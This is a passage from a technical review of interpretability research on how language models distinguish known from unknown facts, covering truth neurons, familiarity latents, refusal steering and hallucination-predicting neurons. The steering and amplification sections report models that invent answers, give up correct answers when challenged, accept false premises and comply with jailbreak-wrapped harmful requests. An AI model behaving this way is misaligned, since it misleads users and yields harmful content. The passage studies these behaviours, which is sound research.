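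These neurons may not encode truth. Li and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly, so the right letter was always the letter the model chose. A neuron that helps turn the model's choice into a letter would pass every step of the selection. Suppressing it would push accuracy on two-option questions towards 50%, and four of the six models ended within one percentage point of 50%.

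The results for OLMo 2 7B give some support to this simpler explanation. Suppressing its 655 selected neurons lowered its TruthfulQA accuracy, which was already close to chance, by 1.4 points. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 22.7 points, to just above the 25% expected from guessing. That looks more like damage to the ability to answer lettered questions than a loss of truthfulness. Li and colleagues noticed similar damage when they tuned their thresholds, and avoided settings that selected so many neurons that the model stopped following instructions. They report no random control for TriviaQA or MMLU, where it would have been most useful.

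Questions on which the model prefers the false answer would distinguish between the two explanations, but Li and colleagues excluded those questions when they chose the neurons.

### Recalling an answer and comparing it

A model could distinguish true answers from swapped ones without any neuron for truth, by retrieving its own answer and comparing it with the text. 佐藤, 高橋 and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on actors and films in *言語モデルにおける既知性判断のメカニズム* (roughly "How Language Models Judge Whether They Know a Fact"). They propose that the model builds up a prediction of the next words in the residual stream and compares it with the actual words, and that the degree of match influences whether the model labels the statement familiar.

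They prompted three models with the start of a sentence, such as "Tom Cruise appeared in", and counted each model's correct film completions as its known facts. They then re-paired the same actors and films into combinations absent from Wikidata, such as Tom Cruise and *Pulp Fiction*. Each actor appears equally often in the true and swapped pairs, and each film almost equally often, so fame alone can't separate the two groups. Guessing each film's most common label would be right about 50% of the time.

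The models then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether they were familiar with each statement:

| Model | Known pairs, correct | Re-paired, correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% | 63.8% | 75.9% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 87.0% | 78.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.2% | 60.0% | 74.1% |

All three models are biased towards "Yes", but they still distinguish the pairs. Just before reading the film's title, they also assign it a higher probability in cases where they later answer "Yes". This fits the proposal, but it is only a correlation.

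To test for a causal link, 佐藤 and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each film on the residual stream at the end of the actor's name. Each classifier detects whether the model is recalling that film, and its weights give a direction to add or subtract. Subtracting the direction for the film in the sentence turned many "Yes" answers into "No", and adding it to re-paired statements turned many "No" answers into "Yes". Directions for unrelated films had a weaker effect. In Llama, the intervention worked best at the sixth of 32 layers, early enough to fit the account that the model enriches the subject before extracting the answer.

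The experiment shows that what the model recalls about the actor affects its judgement of the statement. It doesn't show where or how the model makes the comparison, and 佐藤 and colleagues leave that for later work. An intervention that only made the film less surprising might have the same effect.

This proposal would explain how neurons found on one set of facts could work on another, since a neuron that signals a match could do so for any country or film. Such a neuron would fail on facts that the model has learned wrongly. The experiment couldn't show this because the model correctly recalled all the known facts in it.

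### Do knowledge neurons store facts?

The more basic objection is that knowledge neurons may not hold knowledge. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu et al., 2024) argues that these neurons track patterns of words, including which words tend to occur together. Li and colleagues summarise the critique as saying that the idea of knowledge neurons may be an oversimplification, because the same kind of editing also works on linguistic features. Zining Zhu co-wrote both papers, so the search for truth neurons came partly from a critic of knowledge neurons.

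The objection follows from the attribution formula, which finds neurons that promote a given word after a given prompt, whether the word completes a fact, a grammatical pattern or a common phrase. A neuron that promotes "Dodoma" because the word often appears near "Tanzania" would count as a knowledge neuron for Tanzania's capital.

Dai and colleagues offer some evidence that these neurons respond to more than two names occurring together. Their neurons for Dublin as Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on a sentence that calls Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", with "Dublin" masked. The average was 1.27 on a sentence that calls Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland. Both sentences contain the same two names, so their co-occurrence can't explain the difference. But "the capital and largest city of" is itself a pattern of words, and it makes "Dublin" much easier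 to predict. These two results are also the extremes from a handful of example facts.

Another objection is that the neurons found for a fact may depend on how the question is worded. If a fact has its own neurons, different wordings should lead to the same ones. The group behind the fact-checking tests found that this holds for some facts, but that for many others the neurons change considerably. Dai and colleagues' filter makes this hard to see because it keeps only neurons that recur across most wordings. A fact without a stable set would end up with few neurons or none, which would not show up in an average of about four per fact.

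In the 2025 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues reply that critics of the theory also acknowledge that analysing knowledge neurons often yields meaningful conclusions. They accept that the theory has limits but maintain that it holds under many conditions. The interventions support a modest version of this view, since suppressing a few well-chosen neurons does make a correct answer less likely. However, unstable neurons are a practical problem when comparing true and swapped answers. A researcher who finds neurons with one wording and tests them with another may be averaging over neurons that have little to do with the fact under the second wording.

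## Finding features that fire on known and unknown names

A model may recognise a name before it starts to answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for SAE latents that respond to this recognition in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their dataset covers 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. They read the latents at the last token of each name, labelled the names and filtered the latents as described earlier, then ranked the remaining latents by their lowest separation score across the four types of name.

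In Gemma 2 2B, the top latent for known names is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The top latent for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Each pair differs by only a letter or a word, so the latents aren't just responding to the topic.

In this model, separation scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 of 26, and then level off. In all three models, the latents that work for all four types are concentrated in the middle layers. This fits the account of recall in which early layers first gather information about the subject, since a model must combine "Michael" and "Jordan" before it can recognise the full name.

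Labels based on a model's answers contain mistakes, so Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. This is how often each model's top latents were active on the titles:

| Model | Latent for unknown names | Latent for known names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% | 62.6 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% | 47 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% | 33 points |

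The difference is in the expected direction in every model, but the unknown-name latent does not fire on nearly half of the songs in both Gemma models. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the songs activate neither latent. Some new titles may match older songs or common phrases, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some could have appeared in the training data.

The latents might instead respond to how predictable a token is, because the last word of a famous title is easy to guess from the earlier ones. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found correlations of at most 0.07 between a latent's activation and the probability of the token. This is weaker evidence than it looks. For a latent that is either off or on at a fixed value, and is on for a share p of tokens,

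correlation = difference in predictability × √(p(1 − p))

where the difference is in standard deviations. Gemma 2 2B's known-name latent is on for 0.6% of tokens and has a correlation of 0.067. If its value is roughly constant when it is on, those tokens are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The unknown-name latent's correlation is zero, which counts against the explanation more strongly, although the tokens it responds to also tend to be less predictable than average.

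### Steering with the latents

A latent can separate names without having any effect on the model's replies. To test for an effect, Ferrando and colleagues added the latent's direction to the residual stream at the end of the name and at the template tokens that follow the question:

new vector = old vector + α × latent's direction

They set α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. They then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names and counted refusals, meaning replies in which the model declined to answer because it lacked information rather than for safety reasons.

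The unsteered model refused some of the questions, and steering with the unknown-name latent raised refusals to nearly 100% for all four types. Any change this large might disrupt a model, so they also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength as a control. They also altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in the unknown-name latent's direction, and refusals fell sharply. The SAEs came from the base model, which had no chat training, so chat training seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal.

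Steering with the known-name latent can have the opposite effect. The unsteered model refuses to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but the steered model makes up an answer. Across the 100 questions, though, this steering lowered refusals only slightly.

The results also depend on the steering strength, α. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model invented an answer, Berlin. With α at 200 or 300, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500 it called Barnhorst a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 its reply no longer addressed the question.

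The effects on refusal were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama already refused many questions about unknown names. Steering with its unknown-name latent raised refusals further, but steering with its known-name latent didn't lower them.

Ferrando and colleagues then looked at how the latents affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that extract facts attend more to known names than to unknown ones. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of Leonard's teams. Steering a known name with the unknown-name latent reduced this attention, and steering an unknown name with the known-name latent increased it. They repeated the test with much weaker steering and compared each latent with ten random ones. The table shows how many of the ten it beat by a statistically significant margin:

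| Model | Known-name latent raises attention | Unknown-name latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The second-ranked unknown-name latent in Gemma 2 9B beat nine of the ten, so the poor result there may be specific to the top latent. The tests suggest that an unrecognised name could affect recall by causing later heads to collect less information from it.

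When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B directly whether it was sure it knew a name, it favoured "Yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the latents shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No" only slightly.

### The separate test on right and wrong answers

To compare correct answers with incorrect ones, which none of these experiments does, Ferrando and colleagues used Gemma 2B IT, an older chat model. They recorded its latents at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, and ranked them by the t-statistic described earlier.

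The best latent had an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out questions. In web text, it activates on passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation or a release with "platforms TBA", which makes it a plausible signal of uncertainty.

But an AUROC of 0.73 doesn't require any information about the particular fact. Suppose a researcher asks 500 questions about familiar names and 500 about unfamiliar ones, and the model answers 60% of the first group and 10% of the second correctly. A perfect detector of familiar names, with no information about the facts, would then give these results:

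| Answer | Familiar name | Unfamiliar name | Share with a familiar name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| Incorrect | 200 | 450 | 31% |

Its AUROC would be (1 + 0.86 − 0.31)/2, or about 0.77. Among the familiar names alone, it would be exactly 0.5. A researcher looking for a signal for known facts should therefore also calculate the AUROC within the familiar names.

### Why a name is easier to detect than a fact

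Every training text about Tanzania can make the name more familiar to a model, but only the few that state the country's capital can teach the model that fact. Familiarity is a single property of the name, so one latent could represent it. Whether the model can answer a question correctly depends on the relation as well as the name, so a useful signal would have to differ between "Tanzania's capital" and "Tanzania's highest court".

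Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, used 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians and 240 invented ones to separate these two properties. Brzezinka trained probes on the residual stream to tell real names from invented ones, then tested whether the same probes could predict wrong answers about real names:

| Model | AUROC, real or invented name | AUROC, right or wrong answer |
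|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0.764 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0.722 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0.914 |

Familiarity helps predict errors in Bielik and PLLuM, but less reliably than it predicts whether a name is real. The Qwen result is hard to interpret because the model gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of 240 names. The probes were not trained on correct and incorrect answers, so a probe trained on those labels might predict errors better.

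In Bielik-11B, the familiarity score also rises steadily with the number of visits to a name's Wikipedia page, with a rank correlation of 0.57, so familiarity is a matter of degree in this model. The share of correct answers is 6% for the least-visited tenth of names and rises to only 68% for the most-visited tenth. In Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, the correlation between familiarity score and page visits is only about 0.1.

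Invented names can also look unusual, which makes them easier to detect. Brzezinka matched the number of tokens in real and invented names, but a classifier that used only letter patterns still reached an AUROC of 0.786. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared questions about real places and things with questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream separated the two sets of questions perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But 83% of the questions could be classified correctly using only the length of the name's input vector, which is available before the first layer runs. Much of the perfect score may therefore come from how the names look.

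### How a familiar name can lead to a false answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a network similar to an SAE to find features, then traced how these features influenced one another and the first word of a reply.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question, and "unknown name" features strengthen them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features related to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude replied "Basketball".

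When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened those features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

A model can give a false answer when a name is familiar to it but the requested fact is not. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. For the less famous researcher Josh Batson, none of the "known answer" features were active, and Claude declined without intervention.

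On this account, recognising the name removes the default refusal, and the model then produces a plausible answer. The label "known answer" is misleading in the Karpathy case, because these features were active even though the model didn't know the answer.

The evidence comes from a few prompts, and the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations. Strengthening the "unknown name" features also did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

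### Do models use these latents?

Steering at twice the length of the residual stream vector shows how a model can behave under an extreme change. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tests whether the top latents in Gemma 2 2B have the same effect at values they normally take.

They first reproduced the original results. On 800 held-out names, the known-name latent had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-name latent 0.745. On 400 questions about unknown names, steering with the unknown-name latent at α = 400 raised abstention from 33% to 79%. (Abstention here includes refusing, expressing uncertainty without giving an answer, and objecting that the person or thing doesn't exist.)

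Then, on 400 new questions, they set the latent to a chosen value only at the last token of the name. A value near the top of its normal range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). The much higher value that the original steering produces raised it by 12 points, which is still much less than the effect of the full steering across the rest of the prompt.

Che and Li also copied latent values between matched questions about known and unknown names. In 148 pairs, the model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the question with the unknown name. Copying the unknown-name latent's value from that question into the known-name question reproduced 12% of this difference, and doing the same with the known-name latent reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero, nor were the effects of copying values in the other direction.

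Che and Li also compared common names with rare aliases for the same subjects, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F". Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used the common name. Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common name to the alias raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the known-name latent's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The information that helps recall is therefore present at the end of the name, but this latent carries almost none of it.

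These results don't rule out a role for familiarity in general. Che and Li also tested a direction defined by the average difference between known and unknown names, which can combine many latents. Copying its value from unknown names to known ones transferred 89% of the difference in abstention in Llama 3.1 8B and 27% in Gemma. Copying it from known names to unknown ones removed only 7% of the difference in Llama but 61% in Gemma. The effect of removal may be small in Llama because later layers compensate for the change.

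Removing a direction at a single token can also understate its importance. Che and Li found that removing a direction for refusing instructions lowered refusals by 6 points when done at a single token and by 45 points when done at every layer and position. This may help explain why Ferrando and colleagues saw a large drop after altering all the weights that write to the residual stream, while Che and Li found little effect when they intervened only at the name.

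A replication on a larger model also found that distinguishing known from unknown names was easier to reproduce than controlling refusals. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino trained an SAE on Qwen3.6-27B and found a latent in the middle layers that separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. An ordinary probe scored 0.887, but the difference was within the margin of error. Steering with a single latent had no effect on refusals.

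Switching off 200 latents together made the model invent clearly more answers than switching off random ones did. Wrong answers about known names rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to 0%. The starting figures are strange for names labelled known, so the result is better evidence about invented answers than about recall. A clear difference from a random control also doesn't show that an intervention helps, because its specific effect can be harmful.

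### Recognising a name and declining to answer

A model's activations can distinguish real names from invented ones even if the model never declines to answer. Brzezinka found this in Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B. Each model gave 1,600 answers, 400 of them about invented names, and never refused.

Of the four largest models, only Gemma-4-12B refused to answer. It did so 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for real cities. Familiarity alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap, and Brzezinka attributes it to a habit of caution about biographies.

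In that model, Brzezinka found a direction for familiarity at layer 30 and steered with it. Steering towards "unfamiliar" for 42 well-known athletes raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" for obscure and invented athletes lowered refusals from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Random directions of the same size caused no refusals but often produced nonsense. These effects are stronger than those of single latents in other models, but Brzezinka steered at every position throughout the reply and tested the same athletes used to find the direction. Like the original steering, this experiment doesn't show that the model's normal refusals depend on the direction.

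Galeone and colleagues argue that detecting an unknown name and refusing to answer depend on different directions. They measured the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In four models it was between 0.12 and 0.20, slightly above the level expected by chance. They found an SAE latent in Gemma 2 2B that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Multiplying its activation by up to 50 didn't change how often the model refused.

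The cosine is weak evidence. Galeone and colleagues built both directions from lists of opening words, and both lists promote "I" and suppress "The", which could account for some of the small alignment. One direction can also affect the other despite a low cosine, because later layers can turn a familiarity signal into a refusal. Brzezinka's familiarity direction was nearly at right angles to a refusal direction found 14 layers later, yet it controlled refusals almost completely.

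Galeone and colleagues did get refusals when they rotated the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and steered Gemma with the result. Gemma then refused 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of questions with more plausible invented names. It also wrongly refused about 2% of questions about real things.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found more overlap. They compared three reasons for Qwen3-4B to decline a question: ambiguous wording, an invented name, and a harmful request. For each reason, they wrote pairs of questions that differ only in the relevant part. One such pair asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*. They used the average difference in activations between the paired questions as the direction for each reason.

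Steering with any one of these directions also affected abstention for the other two reasons, so the directions have something in common. Itai and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the question, just before the model begins its reply. A difference between activations for real and invented names at that point can reflect a general tendency to decline as well as a lack of familiarity. Activations at the end of the name are less likely to mix the two, especially in a base model that hasn't learned to refuse.

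Other researchers have used such features to change models. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses latents for known and unknown names in a method for making a model forget information. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, found directions associated with inventing facts about unknown subjects and used them for steering. Yang et al. (2026), in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, train the effect of steering into a model, so that it invents fewer answers without changes to its activations during use.

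## Predicting wrong answers from neurons

Models also make mistakes about names they recognise, so a signal for unfamiliar names will miss many errors. Gao and colleagues looked for neurons that directly predict wrong answers, which they called H-neurons, for "hallucination". For each model, they took the 1,000 TriviaQA questions that it always answered correctly and the 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly, and used CETT to measure each neuron's contribution.

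### How the classifier chose its neurons

Each reply gives two training examples, one averaged over the answer tokens and one over all the other tokens. With one reply per question, that makes 4,000 examples. The 1,000 from the answer tokens of wrong replies are positive, and the other 3,000, including those from the answer tokens of right replies, are negative.

The paper's formula for the labels reverses this and gives the positive label to the answer tokens of right replies. The README for the released code matches the paper's text, so the formula is probably a mistake. The direction matters because Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights. With the labels reversed, the same procedure would return the neurons that contribute more to right answers, which it currently discards.

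The classifier is a logistic regression, which predicts an error from a weighted sum of the neurons' contributions. An L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, pushes most weights to exactly zero. Fewer than 0.1% of the neurons received positive weights. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out replies and the language model's score on TriviaQA with the chosen neurons switched off. They therefore selected partly for neurons that the language model doesn't need to perform well on TriviaQA.

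The labels may also favour neurons that have little to do with errors. Suppose a neuron is active on every answer, right or wrong, and on no other tokens. It is active on all 1,000 positive examples and 1,000 of the 3,000 negative ones, so its AUROC on the training task is (1 + 1 − 0.33)/2, or 0.83. Its AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones is 0.5. Right answers are included among the negatives to exclude such neurons, but the classifier can still give this one a positive weight because it is inactive on two-thirds of the negatives. Some H-neurons may therefore help to produce answers in general, whether right or wrong.

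### How well the neurons predict errors

For testing, Gao and colleagues sampled one reply to each new question, so the test included unstable guesses that the training data left out. They compared the H-neurons with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, put the original accuracy gaps between the two groups at about 15 percentage points on TriviaQA, 15 on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, and 11 on NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches.

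The results on NonExist, the questions about invented subjects, are much less consistent. Random neurons reached 80.9% accuracy in Mistral-7B, so choosing specific neurons could add little there. In Llama-3.1-8B, the H-neurons reached only 43.1%, which would be worse than guessing if the set were balanced.

Part of the problem may be the cutoff, the score above which the classifier predicts an error. The right cutoff for trivia questions may be wrong for invented medicines. A classifier that flags nearly every reply will look accurate on a set of mostly invented answers and poor on one without many. Gao and colleagues switched to AUROC, which needs no cutoff, when they applied their classifiers to base models, because training a model to chat shifts the typical size of its activations. AUROCs for NonExist would show whether scores from the H-neurons rank the replies badly or only the cutoff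 is wrong.

### What happens when the neurons are amplified

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3 while the model was running. They measured how often it went along with the user in four kinds of test:

- questions with a false premise, which the model should correct
- questions that come with a made-up passage contradicting what the model knows
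- correct answers that the user challenges with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- harmful requests wrapped in text designed to get past a model's safety training

Amplifying the neurons generally made the models more compliant. For example, the models more often accepted false premises and gave up correct answers when challenged. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency, which they call over-compliance, to give the reply a prompt calls for even when that reply is false.

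Not every test measures this cleanly. With the made-up passages, the prompt asks the model to answer from the passage, so following it is arguably correct. The third test counts only changes from right to wrong, which would also increase if amplification just made the model less reliable. Counting changes from wrong to right too would help show whether that had happened. Lower reliability is a less plausible explanation for the results on harmful requests, because the judge flags a reply only if it contains harmful information.

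### Ignorance or readiness to answer

An H-neuron could indicate that the model has no stored answer, or that it is ready to answer whether or not it has one. The amplification results favour the second interpretation, because amplifying the neurons made the models less cautious. If the neurons signalled ignorance and the rest of the model used that signal, amplifying them should have made the models more cautious, as steering with the unknown-name latent did in Gemma 2 2B.

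The original comparison can't separate ignorance from readiness to answer, because Gao and colleagues removed refusals. In every incorrect case, the model failed to produce the right answer but answered anyway. A better comparison would use only questions whose answers the model doesn't know, such as questions about invented subjects, and record activations at the end of the prompt. A neuron for ignorance should be equally active whether the model then invents an answer or declines, while a neuron for readiness to answer should be more active when the model invents one.

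The H-neurons don't seem to come from chat training. Classifiers trained on chat models also predicted errors in the corresponding base models, and chat training had changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. Gao and colleagues argue that a readiness to answer can arise before a model is taught to obey users, because next-token prediction rewards fluent continuations whether or not they are true.

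If the neurons promote answering, switching them off might reduce errors. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested this in three models on 200 questions from each of six domains. Setting the neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by 0.06. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero. But in five of the domains, the model chooses between fixed answers, such as the options of a science exam or whether a piece of code is vulnerable. A model that must pick an option can't show that it has become less inclined to answer, so this result is compatible with the over-compliance account, though it counts against the idea that the neurons cause the model to choose a wrong answer over a right one.

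Cavus and colleagues used open questions and compared the chosen neurons with random ones from the same layers:

| Model and questions | Unmodified | H-neurons off | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

They conclude that the neurons affect accuracy more than random neurons do. But switching off neurons that cause errors should raise accuracy, and accuracy fell both when they switched the neurons off and when they doubled them. Their significance test compares the modified model with the unmodified one, not with the random control. On TriviaQA, the gap between chosen and random neurons is only one point. In MedGemma, the random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as switching off the H-neurons did.

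### One neuron standing in for many

Cavus and colleagues predicted Gemma 3 4B's errors on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.811, using only nine of its 348,160 neurons. They counted refusals as wrong answers, so some of these neurons may respond to refusing. The L1 penalty would produce a short list even if thousands of neurons carried the same information, so the small number doesn't show that the signal is confined to these nine.

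Suppose two neurons have almost identical values, and the classifier must put a total weight of 2 on them. The L1 penalty is 2 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets a weight of 1. The penalty therefore doesn't favor keeping both neurons, and small chance differences in the data determine which one is kept. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, so it is 4 for one weight of 2 but only 2 for two weights of 1. The classifier therefore splits the weight between the neurons.

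The data from Gemma 3 4B look much like this. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 chosen neurons correlated more strongly than 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier left out. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier on resampled TriviaQA data, pairs of lists had an average Jaccard overlap (the number of shared neurons divided by the number on either list) of 0.47. Two lists of ten with that overlap share six or seven neurons. Replacing the L1 penalty with L2 changed the ranking much more. At most a quarter of the chosen neurons stayed near the top, and for NQ-Open none did.

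The lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ share four neurons, and random lists of that length would almost never share even one, so the choice isn't completely arbitrary. One of the four, in layer 16, also turns up in MedGemma. No neuron is on all three of Gemma's lists.

The README for the H-neurons code contains another hint that the signal extends beyond the listed neurons. It recommends the L2 penalty to anyone who only wants to detect errors, because using all the neurons typically raises accuracy by 1% to 3%.

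Studies disagree about whether a list of neurons made on one set of questions works on another. Cavus and colleagues' TriviaQA classifier had an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open. Vaddi and Vaddi report an average of 0.783 within a domain and only 0.563 across domains, and conclude that different domains involve different neurons.

The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. BioASQ and NQ-Open consist of factual questions, as TriviaQA does, while the domains of Vaddi and Vaddi include judging the tone of financial news and deciding whether an action is wrong, where a mistake isn't a failure to recall a fact. Some of their classifiers did far worse than chance. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as a sign of opposing mechanisms, but the classifier may simply have relied on a neuron for one of the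 two possible replies. If a model answers "yes" too often on one task and too rarely on another, a neuron for "yes" will correlate with wrong answers on the first and right answers on the second.

### When random neurons do just as well

Derogar Odolou and colleagues tested more directly whether choosing neurons matters. For each of three models, they used 8,000 CounterFact examples, half answered correctly and half incorrectly, and recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They ranked the neurons by the difference between the two classes' averages and kept as many as there are numbers in the residual stream vector (4,096 in Mistral-7B). They then trained linear probes on these neurons and on several control sets of the same size. The AUROCs were:

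| Input to the probe | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons, average of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Low-ranked neurons with variable activations | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Residual stream after the last layer | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

The random neurons did slightly better than the chosen ones in all three models. Without the row for random neurons, the table would seem to strongly support the method, since the chosen neurons did better than the residual stream and the lowest-ranked neurons were useless.

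The lowest-ranked neurons are an unfair comparison because a neuron that barely varies will have a small difference between classes and so rank low. Derogar Odolou and colleagues added the set with variable activations for this reason. They didn't rescale the inputs to the linear probes, so the probes' penalty on large weights also makes it hard to use a neuron whose values are small.

It may seem odd that neurons chosen for separating the classes do no better than a random draw. The ranking scores each neuron separately, so it can pick many that carry the same information. Suppose each neuron's average differs between the classes by d standard deviations, and the values of any two neurons have a correlation of r within each class. The sum of k neurons then differs by

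D = d × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

standard deviations. If the values follow a bell curve, the AUROC is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below D/√2. Let the chosen neurons have d = 0.5 and r = 0.25, and let the random ones be much weaker but independent, with d = 0.1 and r = 0:

| Number of neurons | AUROC, chosen | AUROC, random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

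Adding more of the chosen neurons soon stops improving the prediction because they share the same noise, while adding random ones keeps providing new information. In a real model, random neurons aren't independent, so their curve levels off too. But the example shows that a random set can match a chosen set even when every chosen neuron is five times as informative as a random one.

The chosen neurons in the real models were concentrated in the upper layers, and Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest that many of them encode overlapping information. Randomly drawn neurons come from all the layers.

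Choosing neurons by rank does help when fewer are used. Derogar Odolou and colleagues took between 4 and 256 of the highest-ranked neurons and compared each set with 250 random sets containing the same number of neurons from each layer. On TriviaQA, the chosen neurons beat the random average at every size in all three models, and the gap was largest for the smallest sets. Just 16 chosen neurons did better than a linear probe on the last layer's residual stream. On TruthfulQA, the advantage disappeared above 64 neurons in Mistral and above 128 in Llama, and there was no advantage at any size in Qwen.

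In the original H-neuron result, Gao and colleagues found a gap of 11 to 15 points between H-neurons and random neurons. But they compared very small sets, and at that size chosen neurons should beat random ones even if the information is spread throughout the model. The gap shows that H-neurons are unusually informative for their number, but not that the signal is confined to them.

### Medical questions

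Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found a similar pattern in four models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no medical questions. Chosen neurons clearly outperformed random ones only in sets smaller than about 50, and random sets matched them at around 300. The researchers also ranked the neurons in one layer twice, by CETT and by part of the raw activation. The two rankings shared at most four of their top 50 neurons, yet probes based on the two measures performed almost equally well.

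An L1 penalty kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons from a single layer in these models, while in Cavus and colleagues' work it kept nine from the whole of Gemma 3 4B. The number kept depends on the number of examples, the strength of the penalty and the scale of the inputs, so it is a poor measure of how many neurons carry the signal.

There is a problem with the medical results, however. Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four benchmarks with very different error rates. Meditron-7B, for example, was wrong on 74% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on 5% of those in an automatically generated set. A probe can therefore predict errors well just by recognising the benchmark. The last column below gives the AUROC of a detector that knows only which benchmark a question comes from, calculated from the published counts of right and wrong answers:

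| Model | Probe | 500 random neurons | Benchmark alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.67 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, nearly all of the probe's success comes from distinguishing which benchmark a question belongs to. Within MedQA, a probe trained on Meditron's activations had an AUROC of only 0.58. A probe on random neurons should distinguish the benchmarks well, since a question's format probably affects most neurons in a layer.

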